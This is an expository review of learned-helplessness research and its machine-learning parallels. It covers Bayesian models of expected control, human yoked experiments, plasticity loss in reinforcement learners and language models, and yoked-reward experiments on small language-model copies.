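In 2009 Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan proposed a Bayesian model of helplessness along these lines. They treated it as a prior, which is what an agent believes about a task before it has any evidence from the task itself. A simple version appears in a related paper by Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, in *Psychiatry*. There, control means that an action keeps producing the same outcome. If an agent has tried an action N times and received reward r on N(r) of them, it expects to receive r next time with probability

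P(r) = (α × B(r) + N(r)) / (α + N)

B(r) is the probability the agent gave to r before trying the action, and α is how erratic the agent thinks actions are. When α is close to zero, the agent expects past outcomes to repeat, but when α is very large, it thinks they are almost useless for predicting future ones.

Suppose slot machines pay between 1 and 5 points, and a familiar machine has paid 2 points twice and 4 points three times, an average of 3.2. An untried machine should pay 3 on average. With one pull left, the familiar machine is the better choice. With two pulls left, an agent that expects a lot of control should try the new machine, because a payout of 4 or 5 would probably repeat, and after a lower one the agent can go back. It can expect about 6.7 points by trying the new machine and 6.4 by staying. An agent that expects little control has little reason to explore, because even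 if it finds a machine that pays 5, the next pull could pay any amount from 1 to 5.

Huys and colleagues acknowledge that this notion of control is too simple. If every action reliably led to the same outcome, the agent would have no control, but it would have a lot by this measure.

The researchers tested the idea on 17 healthy people and 15 people with depression, who chose between slot machines in 100 imaginary casino rooms. The machines paid erratically in the first 50 rooms and fairly reliably in the rest. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire chose as if they expected less control, mainly in the second half, after they had played the erratic machines. The researchers could correctly classify 83% of participants as healthy or depressed using only their expected control and sensitivity to reward. But the healthy participants could win up to $50, while the patients could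 not be paid for ethical reasons. This difference alone might have made the patients care less about points.

In *Learned helplessness and generalization*, Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013) modeled how experience in one task changes expectations about others, as in the step from 0.5 to 0.12 above. Their companion paper, *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, adds that the less control an agent expects, the less it gains by working out what to do. An agent that expects little control would put less thought as well as less effort into a task, and an observer could easily mistake this for a lost ability.

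Some evidence suggests that people carry a general expectation about acting from one task to another. In *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, 279 people chose between accepting a guaranteed loss and paying for a chance to avoid it, in two tasks with different framing. The model that best fitted their choices used a single prior for each person across both tasks. However, the experiment measured these priors without trying to change them, so it doesn't show that failure lowers them.

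### Rare rewards or no control?

An agent without control also gains less from trying, so poor results might make it passive whatever it believes about control. Teodorescu and Erev tried to separate the effect of poor results from the effect of believing one has no control in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence* (2014).

In one experiment, 120 students each had a screen with 120 keys and 100 chances to press one. They lost one point for pressing a new key, but had a 10%, 20% or 100% chance of earning 11 points, depending on their group. Pressing a key they had already tried didn't change their score. For the first 50 trials, half the students had no control over their rewards. They received 11 points whenever their partner in the other half found a reward, whichever key they pressed. They still lost a point for each new key, so their best strategy was to stick to old ones. From trial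 51, they had the same control as their partners.

| Chance that a new key paid | Students with control throughout | Yoked students |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | New keys fell from about 70% of presses to 40% | The same fall |
| 20% | New keys stayed at about 70% | Fell to about 40% and stayed low after control returned |
| 100% | Explored more than yoked students by trials 26 to 50 | Caught up as soon as control returned |

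Helplessness persisted after control returned only in the 20% condition, and even there the difference was no longer statistically significant in the last 25 trials. Teodorescu and Erev suggest that people decide by recalling a few past cases. Someone who recalls three earlier tries of new keys will remember no reward 73% of the time if one key in ten gives a reward, and 51% of the time if one in five does. Beliefs about control followed a different pattern. When students predicted the results of another player's moves, the yoked students saw less connection between moves and rewards only in the 100% condition, where they had recovered at once.

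With 20 students per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in beliefs. The result at 10% is also weak evidence that people explore too little, because a new key gained them only a tenth of a point on average, and nobody could tell from a few dozen presses whether the true rate was above the break-even point of one in eleven. In the 20% condition, the yoked students still chose new keys on about 40% of trials after control returned, so on average each had about 20 opportunities to notice that new keys now earned points and old ones didn't. Unless some of them had stopped exploring entirely, which the average wouldn't show, they were slow to learn from the evidence they collected.

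Hew and Bramley, in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, found that people who had poor control over a task acted less even after their control improved. Their 93 participants tried to keep one slider in a target zone by moving two others, whose effects on it they had to discover. They lost one point for each move and earned five for each 2.5 seconds in the zone. During three training rounds, half the participants had sliders with weak and unpredictable effects. In three test rounds everyone had good control, but these participants made about 4.6 fewer moves than the others. The width of the target zone, which affected how often participants were rewarded, made no significant difference.

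Hew and Bramley also calculated what would have happened without each move. In training, about 15% of moves earned a reward that would otherwise have been missed when the zone was wide, compared with 4% when it was narrow. Yet people who trained with the wide zone were not more active later. But the zone stayed the same width in the test, and a narrow target may simply take more moves to hit, which could have canceled out any discouragement. Poor control also came with much more random noise, so the experiment can't show whether the lack of control or the noise discouraged people. Together, the two studies make it doubtful that either rare reward or lack of control is always the cause of reduced exploration.

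### Actors and spectators

Neither experiment shows how people work out whether they have control. Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues studied this in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability* (2022), using a task without rewards. Participants saw a circle, a square or a triangle, chose one of three colors, and then saw the next shape. Under some rules the color usually determined the next shape, and under others the current shape did. The rules changed without warning. The researchers occasionally asked participants to predict which shape would follow each of two colors. Different predictions implied that participants thought their choice mattered. The researchers made the uncontrollable rules as predictable as the controllable ones, so participants could not mistake uncertainty for a lack of control.

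According to Ligneul and colleagues, people compare two ways of predicting the next shape. An "actor" model uses both the current shape and the chosen color, while a "spectator" model uses only the current shape. Suppose a triangle appears after the actor model gave it a probability of 0.9 and the spectator model gave it 0.4. The difference of 0.5 is evidence that the choice had an effect. If choices have no effect, knowing them doesn't improve the predictions, so the difference stays around zero. People keep a running tally of these differences and conclude that they have control once the tally passes a threshold. Among the first 50 participants, this account correctly predicted 72% of the implied judgments about control, compared with 67% for the actor model alone. In brain scans of another 32 people, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the region that detects control in rats, was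 related to the difference between the two models' predictions.

In a further experiment, 54 people first received mild electric shocks. Half could learn to avoid them by pressing the right one of six buttons, and their yoked partners could not. Everyone then did the task with the shapes, without shocks. The yoked group needed clearly more evidence before inferring control. They were no slower to make predictions, and they were correct 61% of the time compared with 65% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lack of control over the shocks seems to have changed what people inferred in an unrelated task without much reducing their ability to do it.

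This is some of the best human evidence that inferences carry over, but the task measured beliefs about control and gave participants no opportunity to give up. Because every participant received shocks, the experiment also can't show whether lacking control raised the threshold or having control lowered it. The original account and the default-passivity account disagree on much the same question.

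In the yoked group, the more anxious people were, the more they relied on the spectator model. *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility* links such anxiety to expecting one's surroundings to keep changing. Someone who expects constant change has less reason to think that what worked once will work again, so a success could be less persuasive to them.

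### The transfer test

An experimenter can use a transfer test to find out how far an agent's passivity extends. After the agent gives up on an unsolvable task, the experimenter gives it a different task that it could solve. If it tries as hard as an agent that never failed, it has stopped only where stopping made sense, which suggests that it revised its policy only narrowly.

Passivity on the new task is harder to interpret. The agent may have inferred that it generally lacks control, it may be passive by default, or it may have lost an ability that the new task requires. The last of these can happen to people. *Context-specific allocation of attentional control in anxiety and uncontrollability* describes experiments in which unsolvable tasks made people worse at controlling their attention and thinking flexibly.

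A transfer test can also miss a real effect. If the new task is so easy that almost any attempt succeeds, discouraged agents recover within a trial or two, and if it is very hard, everyone gives up. Teodorescu and Erev's results suggest that only tasks of intermediate difficulty will show a difference.

It is also unclear how different the new task should be. If it closely resembles the old one, a sensible agent should expect it to be unsolvable too. If the two have nothing in common, even an agent that generalizes a lot may start fresh. The number of attempts left also matters. With a belief of 0.12 and the payoffs above, an agent should not try if it has nine attempts left, but should try at least once if it has ten.

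### Six further tests

Separating the explanations requires tests on which they predict different results, as Schulz and Scheuber recommend for any claim about a psychological process. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is true. A narrow policy revision leaves the agent willing to try new tasks, so for that explanation the cue, the larger reward and the forced success apply to the original task once it has become solvable.

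| Test | Narrow policy revision | General inference of no control | Default passivity | Lost ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoked comparison on a new task | No difference | Yoked subjects do worse | Yoked subjects do worse | No difference, unless control prevents the damage |
| Cue that the task has changed | Tries again | Tries again if the cue is convincing | Little change | No improvement |
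| Larger reward | Tries again if it is large enough | Tries again if it is large enough | Little change | No improvement |
| One forced success | Tries again | Tries again if the success is convincing | May recover, if it detects control | Still fails |
| Earlier control | No effect on a new task | Protects | Protects | No protection, unless control prevents the damage |
| Blocked detection of control in a subject that has control | Tries a new task normally | Tries normally, unless the block makes it infer that it has no control | Becomes passive | No effect, unless protection depends on detecting control |

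General inference and default passivity predict the same results for the yoked comparison and for earlier control, the two findings for which the dog experiments are best known. Their predictions differ most clearly when an experiment blocks the detection of control, as silencing the prefrontal cortex did in rats.

Increasing the reward should also separate helplessness from a reasonable decision to stop. In the worked example, an agent whose belief has fallen to 0.12 should make a single attempt if success is worth more than about 27. At 0.027, success must be worth more than about 121. Default passivity shouldn't depend on this calculation, although a strong enough incentive might overcome it. The test is difficult to run with shock because the reward is relief, and making relief more valuable means making the shock worse. The stronger shock that Overmier and Seligman tried may therefore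 have added stress as well as incentive.

One success should change an agent's mind less when success often comes by coincidence. Suppose 10% of attempts at an uncontrollable task appear to succeed because the outcome would have happened anyway. Ten failures then lower the agent's belief in control to 0.075, and one success raises it only to 0.20, still below one third. A second success raises it to 0.42. An agent that reasons well may therefore go back to doing nothing after its first success, as some of the dogs did. But three of the passive dogs needed far more than two forced crossings. Inference alone can explain those dogs only if they thought coincidences were very common or began with a much lower belief in control.

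Default passivity and lost ability both predict that cues and rewards will make little difference. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to get the subject to act and then see whether it learns. The dogs that the experimenters dragged to safety did learn, but the isolated spinal cord does not. A yoked comparison and a test of the effect of earlier control can't be used to distinguish a passive subject from an impaired one, because the cord gives the same results as default passivity in both.

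### Do the explanations exclude each other?

As defined here, helplessness and policy revision can occur together, though they are often presented as alternatives. Take the agent that inherits 80% of its lowered belief and then gives up on a task it could solve. If an otherwise identical agent that had control goes on to solve the task, this is a helplessness effect. It is also a policy revision, because the agent changed what it does in response to evidence about what is worth doing. The original account describes this kind of revision. Helplessness excludes policy revision only if we reserve the word for passivity that doesn't depend on evidence, such as default passivity or a lost ability.

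Inference and unlearned reactions can also work together, with a learned belief triggering an unlearned reaction. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2022), in *A Computational Model of Hopelessness and Active-Escape Bias in Suicidality*, simulated an agent with both a flexible system, which chooses actions for their expected results, and a Pavlovian one, which reacts to situations in a fixed way. Each system has more influence the more likely it seems to bring about what the agent wants. When the agent comes to believe that every available action will probably fail, the flexible system loses influence and the fixed reactions take over.

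Losing belief in control can make someone act more, so an experimenter who looked only for passivity would miss this effect. The simulated agent became more likely to act when an unpleasant sound was already playing, even if holding still would stop it. Millner and others had found the same tendency in people with suicidal thoughts or behavior.

Whether giving up is reasonable is a separate question from what caused it. The agent that carries over 80% of its lowered belief reasons correctly if its tasks really are that closely related. People's explanations of failure can be right or wrong in the same way. A student who decides that she isn't intelligent in effect carries most of her lowered belief over to the next test, while one who blames an unlucky version of the test carries over very little. An animal raised in a laboratory cage, where almost nothing depends on what it does, may reasonably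 expect a new apparatus to be uncontrollable, even though this expectation will keep it from escaping a box with an open side.

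## Reinforcement learners that lose the ability to learn

An artificial learner can fail at a task even when its memory holds the experience it needs, because training can leave its neural network unable to learn from new evidence. This is a loss of ability rather than a decision to stop. Other learners fail because they no longer try the actions that would work. Both failures produce poor scores, so they can look alike from outside.

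### Learning from stored experience

A deep reinforcement learner uses a neural network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. At every step it stores the situation, its action, the reward and the next situation in a memory called a replay buffer. To learn, it draws old steps from the buffer at random and compares the network's estimate for each with a target:

target = reward + γ × estimated value of the next situation

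The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an action earned 1 point, the network's estimate for the next situation is 10, and γ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the network had estimated 6, the update shifts its weights slightly to move the estimate toward 10. Many agents also have a second network that chooses the actions and is trained to favor those with high estimates.

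Part of every target comes from the network itself, so an early mistake can distort what it learns later. Drawing at random from a growing buffer also reuses old experience more than new. If an agent draws one stored step for each new one over a million steps, it uses the step stored at time *t* about ln(1,000,000 / *t*) times. That is 9.2 times for the hundredth step and 0.7 times for a step stored halfway through. Making more updates per step lets the agent learn more from scarce data, but it also repeats the early steps more often.

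### The primacy bias

The idea that such repetition can do lasting damage comes from *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022). They took the term "primacy bias" from psychology, where it describes people's tendency to rely on the first facts they hear and neglect later ones.

In the first experiment, an agent learned to make a simulated four-legged robot run. Normally, it updated its networks once per step. In a variant called heavy priming, the agent collected data from 100 steps, made 100,000 updates on that data alone, and then trained normally. It had still not recovered after almost a million more steps.

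Nikishin and colleagues tested whether the primed agent failed because it behaved too badly to collect anything worth learning from. They trained another agent with nine updates per step, which also did poorly, and gave its stored experience to a new agent with random initial weights. The new agent's scores rose quickly and approached the best possible. It also collected its own experience during training, but it started with the same data that the failing agent had been unable to use.

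The researchers' remedy, which follows from this result, was to periodically replace the last layers of the network with random weights, or the whole network for one small agent, while keeping the replay buffer. The table gives the average score of the middle half of the runs. The two benchmarks use different scales.

| Agent and benchmark | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
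| Soft Actor-Critic, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | 569 | 762 |

The researchers picked the best settings separately for agents with and without resets, so the comparison is fair. The confidence intervals overlap only for Soft Actor-Critic. Resets helped most when an agent made many updates per step, and at 32 updates they more than doubled Soft Actor-Critic's score. Emptying the buffer as well made performance much worse. Resets caused only brief dips in performance when the task was making a simulated cheetah run, which the agent mastered without them.

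### How a network loses plasticity

The primacy bias is one case of plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) counts a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than the same training would improve a freshly initialized one. Plasticity loss differs from forgetting, in which a network learns the new task but loses the ability to do the old one.

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms. One is that some of a network's units may become dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If that happens for every input, slightly changing the unit's weights doesn't change its output, so training has no signal for reviving it. Another is that the network's weights may grow. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 1 by only 1%, so a network with large weights can take much longer to change its behavior.

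A third proposal is that many of the network's units come to respond to the same features. The network can then make fewer distinctions, and a new task may depend on one it has lost. Shifting targets may drive all of these changes. A reinforcement learner's targets change whenever its estimates do, and its data change whenever its behavior does, so it keeps refitting its network to a slightly different problem.

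*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), a preprint by Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues that preceded their 2024 paper in *Nature*, showed that networks can also lose the ability to learn outside reinforcement learning. They trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in a row and found that this loss could be severe. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few little-used units to random weights while the rest of the network trains as usual.

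The *Nature* paper also used a simulated robot called Slippery Ant, which walks on ground whose friction changes every two million steps. A standard agent's performance eventually collapsed. Penalizing large weights prevented the collapse, and adding continual backpropagation improved performance further.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, dispute why these remedies work. The agent in this task draws each movement from a bell curve centered on the movement its network outputs. The width of the curve, σ, sets how much the agent explores, and it usually shrinks during training. Grieco and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that updates become unstable as σ shrinks. The gradient, which drives each update, grows roughly as 1/σ, and the curvature of the objective grows as 1/σ². Halving σ therefore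 roughly doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature, so a step size that used to be safe may overshoot.

They then repeated the Slippery Ant experiment 100 times per method and recorded σ. σ shrank less with the remedies that prevented collapse. A standard agent given the σ values from an agent trained with the weight penalty did about as well as that agent, without using the penalty itself. Cutting the learning rate as σ shrank also prevented collapse, but that agent's reward stayed just above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for other methods. When exploration was switched off for the final test, agents trained with continual backpropagation scored about 20% lower than those trained with the weight penalty alone, which contradicts the earlier ranking.

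Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ can fully explain how well the remedies work. The evidence is good for this type of agent on this task, but image classifiers also lose plasticity, and they have no σ. Both this paper and *AltNet* acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a general cause.

### Plasticity in language models

Most of the early evidence came from small networks. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language.

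More training at first made most of the models better at learning Vietnamese, but eventually it made all of them worse. The smallest model began to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. Doubling a model's size made the decline begin about 1.8 times later. By this trend, a model with a billion parameters would begin to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. Three small models also declined when they were trained on all eight languages mixed together, so the decline does not require abrupt changes of task.

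The effect was small, at most a few percent in the larger models. The measure averages a model's errors over all of its Vietnamese training, so a model that started out worse at Vietnamese would also score worse, even if it learned just as fast.

None of the proposed mechanisms matched the decline in every model. The average weight shrank for 12 cycles in one model while learning got worse, and the weights grew in another while learning improved. Dormant units made up more than 95% of one layer in a medium-sized model, but their share did not rise after the fifth cycle in a smaller model that was deteriorating faster. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the parts that select which earlier words to use, had come to focus on almost nothing or on everything equally, but this did not track the decline either.

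Developers often train a language model to imitate good answers and then improve it with reinforcement learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that too much imitation training makes reinforcement learning less effective. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the same mathematics examples either 2 or 32 times. The model trained on them 32 times started out slightly better, solving 15.8% of a set of test problems at the first attempt compared with 15.2%, but it gained much less from reinforcement learning. Its weights changed less even though its gradients were larger.

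The overtrained model also had an entropy of 0.024 instead of 0.184. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next words, so a value this low means that it strongly favored a few of them. Extra attempts at a problem helped it less because it tended to write similar answers each time. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, so the model had less to learn from, in addition to having more trouble learning.

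*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can reduce the number of problems a model is able to solve. The model learns from its own attempts, so it gets most of its reward from the problems it happens to solve early, and the resulting updates can make it worse at others.

### Which remedies work

Several remedies restore learning in particular systems, even though their effects don't settle what went wrong.

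| Remedy | Where it helped | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting layers and keeping the stored experience | Atari games and simulated robots | Performance drops after each reset, and the agent needs a buffer |
| Penalizing large weights | Slippery Ant | Did not replace resets in Nikishin and colleagues' tests, and a standard penalty did not save the multilingual models |
| Resetting little-used units | Image recognition and Slippery Ant | Later results on Slippery Ant dispute its advantage |
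| Restoring exploration noise | Slippery Ant and a robot arm | Applies only to agents that explore through such noise |
| Averaging with the original model, then resetting selected neurons | Overtrained language models | Needs a copy of the original model |

The clearest evidence of recovery comes from the robot arm. Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach targets and then locked its first joint. They reset σ to its starting value in some agents, which solved the altered task within 100 rounds of training and did much better than the others. On a real arm, the reset policy was also more accurate across 50 targets, though the researchers tested only one trained policy per method.

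Liu and colleagues averaged each overtrained language model's weights with its weights from before imitation training, then returned the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence to their original values. Reinforcement learning worked again, and the repaired models did better on unfamiliar kinds of task than moderately trained ones.

### How far the comparison with helplessness goes

A primed agent resembles the dogs of 1967 in some respects. Its early history harms it, it later fails at a task that an otherwise identical agent can learn, and the failure lasts. Most of the dogs recovered within two days of a single session, but the agent's failure lasts longer because rest doesn't change its network's weights.

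But a learner can lose the ability to learn without failing first. The overtrained language model had done very well at imitation, and the multilingual models lost plasticity during ordinary training. These experiments didn't involve a lack of control either. The primed robot's rewards depended on its actions throughout, and the two versions differed only in how many updates they made. Testing whether control matters requires a yoked comparison, which researchers have only recently tried with trained networks.

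No measurement showed that the primed agent had stopped trying, either. Schulz and Scheuber classify what it lost as an ability. In the original account, slow learning comes from an expectation that actions are useless, whereas the primed network had overfitted to 100 steps. Its closest counterpart in an animal is the isolated spinal cord, which also loses the ability to learn.

Success also affected the dogs and the agents differently. The experimenters cured the passive dogs by making them succeed. In one of Nikishin and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to swing up a pole and got a reward only for succeeding. About 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal, but it didn't learn from them, as one would expect if it had lost the ability to learn. After resets, the same kind of agent learned a nearly perfect policy.

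Plasticity loss is therefore a rival explanation whenever a trained machine appears helpless. To rule it out, Schulz and Scheuber recommend a control trained for the same number of steps, either on neutral data or with rewards that don't depend on the supposed state.

### Agents that never find the reward

The pole-swinging agent would have had a different problem if its buffer had contained no successes. Its network might have been able to learn but had nothing to learn from. This is collapsed exploration, which is closer to giving up than losing the ability to learn is.

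Many agents choose the action with the highest estimated value but pick one at random some of the time, say on 10% of steps. With four possible actions, each of the other three comes up on 2.5% of steps. If reaching the reward takes five particular moves in a row that the agent doesn't currently favor, it will make them about once in 100 million tries. Because it almost never gets the reward, its estimates for those moves stay low and it keeps favoring other actions.

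Some researchers add a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent when it encounters something it failed to predict. The bonus fades once the agent can predict what will happen, so it may not get the agent out of a place where outcomes are predictably bad.

The buffer's contents help distinguish collapsed exploration from plasticity loss. If the buffer contains successes but the agent doesn't improve, the agent has a learning problem. If the buffer contains none, adding successes from another agent should be enough to fix collapsed exploration, but not plasticity loss. The two failures can also occur together. In the Slippery Ant experiments, shrinking σ both reduced exploration and destabilized the updates in agents that had been performing well.

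### Simulated helplessness and what its designers built in

In *The Agency Circuit*, Shahid (2026) describes agents caught in a trap as helpless. The agents search a 20-by-20 grid for a goal worth 10 points. They lose 0.01 points per move, or 0.1 points inside a 5-by-5 trap in the middle. Two standard agents, one of them with a curiosity bonus, almost never reached the goal, and once they entered the trap, they stayed there for nearly the whole episode. An agent with an added rescue system usually escaped.

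The trap is controllable, though, because stepping out of it cuts the penalty for each move by nine tenths, even for an agent that has never found the goal. (The paper's map of the grid gives the trap's penalty as 2 points, which would make the reduction even larger.) An agent that had learned correctly from its punishments would leave. The agents also had no option to stay still, and in the example shown, the standard agent moved in a loop. Poor exploration or poor learning could explain this behavior without any belief that action is useless.

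Shahid modeled the rescue system on the raphe and the prefrontal cortex. One network produces a "helplessness" score, but it learns to predict punishment rather than a lack of control. The "control" score rises whenever the system intervenes, whether or not the intervention achieves anything. The system intervenes only inside the trap, whose location Shahid specified, by making one random move. A standard agent that made extra random moves in the same cells might do as well, but Shahid did not test one.

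The agent also succeeded on a new version of the grid, in which any move inside the trap sent it back to the start. Random moves can't have helped there, because every move had the same result. Schulz and Scheuber add that Shahid compared agents of different designs rather than identical agents trained with and without the trap.

Hu (2026), in *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors*, simulated agents that face threats, opportunities and possible allies. A separate small network predicted the value of each action. Some agents cared about social standing gained through dominance, and others about standing gained by helping others. The dominance-seeking agents chose "learned helplessness" 15.2% of the time under severe threats and never under mild or moderate ones. The helpful agents never chose it.

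Hu gave the agents learned helplessness as one of their options, to use when they predicted that every other action would turn out too badly. The model could therefore show only when and how often agents would use it, although Hu writes that strategies such as learned helplessness "emerge naturally without being hardwired". Hu varied how strong the threats were but not whether the agents could control them. If doing nothing really avoids harm that every action would bring, the agent has control in the strict sense, and its inaction is a sensible choice.

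The differences between runs are more interesting, because Hu did not build them into the model. In 1,000 further runs under severe threats, 704 agents chose helplessness about 20% of the time and 296 hardly ever did, although all had the same settings. Hu attributes this to the random order of early events. If that is right, the effect resembles the primacy bias, but testing the explanation would require deliberately varying the order.

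In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) produced seven disorder-like patterns, each by changing one feature of the agent's rewards or how much it discounted the future. To model depression, Prasad added a penalty for every step forward. Agents without the penalty moved forward on 81% of steps. A small penalty reduced this to between 71% and 73%, and a larger one reduced it to zero. Prasad accepts that such results only confirm that the change works as intended. An agent that stops moving when the penalty exceeds the reward has revised its policy correctly.

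When Prasad removed the changes, the agents with mania, compulsive checking or addiction returned to normal with further training, but those with anxiety or post-traumatic stress did not. These outcomes were not written into the rewards. In the post-traumatic stress version, a shock on the shortest route had taught the agent to take a long detour, and an agent that always takes the detour never finds out that the shock is gone. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) also reports simulated navigators that kept making long detours around places they had learned to avoid, even when they could see the whole map.

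Prasad's avoidant agents recovered once training gradually returned them to the feared situation. Like the passive dogs, they could still learn and lacked only the experience.

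## Trained copies with and without control over their rewards

In 2026, Schulz used copies of a small language model to run the yoked comparison that the experiments on plasticity loss had lacked. Schulz tested whether a copy whose rewards had depended on its answers would later learn a new task faster than an identical copy that had received the same rewards whatever it answered.

### A game with two buttons

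Schulz trained 37.7 million of the roughly 600 million parameters in Qwen3-0.6B. In the game, the model reads a short text and answers A or B, twice. Before making the copies, Schulz taught the model to answer BA in this game and AB in a second one.

Each copy played the game 512 times, in 64 batches of eight, with one update to its weights after each batch. A copy with control got a reward of 1 on 90% of the plays in which it answered BA and on 10% of the others. On each play, its yoked twin got the same reward the first copy had got. Either copy lost 0.2 whenever it started with B, to represent the effort of pressing a panel. Every update also included practice at the second game. Reference copies did only this practice and were not trained on rewards.

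The twins soon behaved differently. Across eight pairs, the copies with control answered BA on 99% of plays and the yoked copies on 15%. The yoked copies mostly answered AA, which avoided the cost.

Schulz then cleared the prompt and reset the training algorithm, so only the weights could carry anything over. The new task was a similar game with the answers X and Y. Each copy learned all four possible answer sequences in separate runs of 32 updates. Schulz measured a copy's expected reward, minus costs, at the start and six times during training. Its gain was the average of the six later measurements minus the first.

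The copies with control gained 4.02 points more than their twins on average (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16), where a point is a hundredth of a reward. The copy with control gained more in all eight pairs. Both groups were close to the maximum after 16 updates, so the difference was in how fast they learned.

The copies with control started slightly behind their twins on two of the four sequences, which gave them more room to gain. But after four updates they were about 10 and 12 percentage points more likely than their twins to give the right sequence in those two cases, so the extra room cannot explain the result.

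The advantage was 3.02 points across eight newly trained starting models and 3.90 points across four versions of a model about three times as large. It nearly disappeared for the sequence corresponding to AB. Every copy had kept practicing AB in the second game and already produced that sequence often, so it had less to learn.

### Benefit or damage?

The difference between the twins could mean that control had helped one copy or that the lack of it had harmed the other. Schulz compared both with the reference copies, using one new pair from each of the eight new starting models:

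| Comparison | Difference in gain, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control minus yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Control minus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |

The yoked copies learned about as fast as the reference copies, and the interval allows a deficit of at most 0.22 points. If rewards without control had damaged the yoked copies, they should have learned more slowly. Schulz concludes that the effect is mostly a benefit of control.

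This resembles default passivity in that the difference comes from something the subject with control gains. On that account, however, control only made up for the harm the shocks did to the dogs. The copies had suffered no harm to undo, and control put them ahead of copies without such training.

Schulz considers it an open question whether animals can also gain from control in this way. There is some evidence that they can, since Volpicelli's rats with earlier control learned to escape better than rats that had never been shocked.

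The comparison with the reference copies also has a weakness. The yoked copies could not influence their rewards, but they learned to avoid the cost, so strictly speaking they had some control. If learning this made them faster learners, it could have hidden some damage from the uncontrollable rewards. Schulz acknowledges that the comparison measures only the net result of these two effects.

### Identical answers, different rewards

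Control also changed what the copies practiced. The copy with control had given the same answer hundreds of times while its twin had varied its answers, and this alone might affect later learning. To check, Schulz trained further copies to imitate the answers of the copies with control, in the same order but without the rewards. These clones gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control, so most of the benefit could have come from practice.

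A second experiment, with 16 pairs, removed this difference. Schulz wrote the answers in advance, and both copies in a pair trained on the same answers in the same order. Two of the eight plays in each batch had the answer BA. One copy was always rewarded for those two plays, and the other for two plays that Schulz drew at random. Neither copy received any penalties.

The new task was also less like the old one, with three possible answers at each of three turns and a different format. This time Schulz trained the copies directly on the correct sequence and measured the probability that they would produce it, averaged over the first eight updates. The copies whose rewards had followed their answers gained 8.67 points more, with an interval of 7.71 to 9.45, and were ahead in all 16 pairs. They also started 2.92 points higher. The gain excludes this difference, but a higher starting probability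 can affect how quickly it rises.

This is good evidence that the link between answers and rewards matters even when the answers are the same. But the second experiment had no reference copies, so it cannot show whether rewards that followed the answers helped or random ones did harm. The first experiment can make that distinction, but it cannot separate the effect of control from the effect of practice. Adding reference copies to the second experiment would address both problems.

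It is also possible that what helps is being pushed steadily in one direction. The training rule compares each play's reward with the average of the other seven. With two rewards in a batch, a rewarded answer gets a push of 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, and an unrewarded one gets 0 − 2/7 = −2/7. In the copy with control, each batch therefore pushes BA up by 12/7 in total. In its twin, a BA play earns a reward a quarter of the time, so its average push is

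¼ × 6/7 − ¾ × 2/7 = 0

The random rewards still change the weights after every batch, but the changes tend to cancel. The clones' results suggest the same explanation. They had no rewards to control, but training steadily pushed them toward one answer, and they got most of the benefit. Schulz lists this as an open question.

### A difference in how the weights respond

To find the source of the advantage, Schulz built a simplified model of each copy in the first experiment. The model consisted of the copy's answers at the start of the new task and its Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each weight would change those answers. Even if a copy and its twin started with the same answers, raising a certain weight slightly could make the right answer 2 points more likely in one and only 1 point more likely in the other.

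The simplified models predicted the advantage before the copies trained on the new task. Their predictions ranged from 3.08 to 5.39 points across sequences, and the actual advantages ranged from 3.27 to 5.39. When Schulz gave both twins the starting model's Jacobian, the predicted advantage almost vanished, and swapping the twins' Jacobians reversed it.

The advantage in the first experiment therefore came from how the copies responded to training, not from the answers they began with, so an ordinary test of a model's answers could miss it. How the earlier rewards produced the difference is still unknown.

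### Slow learning without giving up

The yoked copies could not give up on the new task, because they always had to answer. In the first experiment, the training algorithm also calculated the expected reward from the probabilities of all four sequences, so a copy, unlike a dog that never jumps, could learn about a sequence it almost never chose. In Schulz and Scheuber's terms, the experiments measured the copies' ability rather than their disposition.

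The yoked copies came closest to giving up in the first game, when they stopped answering B at the first turn. Schulz compares this with the yoked dogs pressing their panels less. Stopping was also the right decision, because B reduced their reward by 0.2 and brought them nothing in return.

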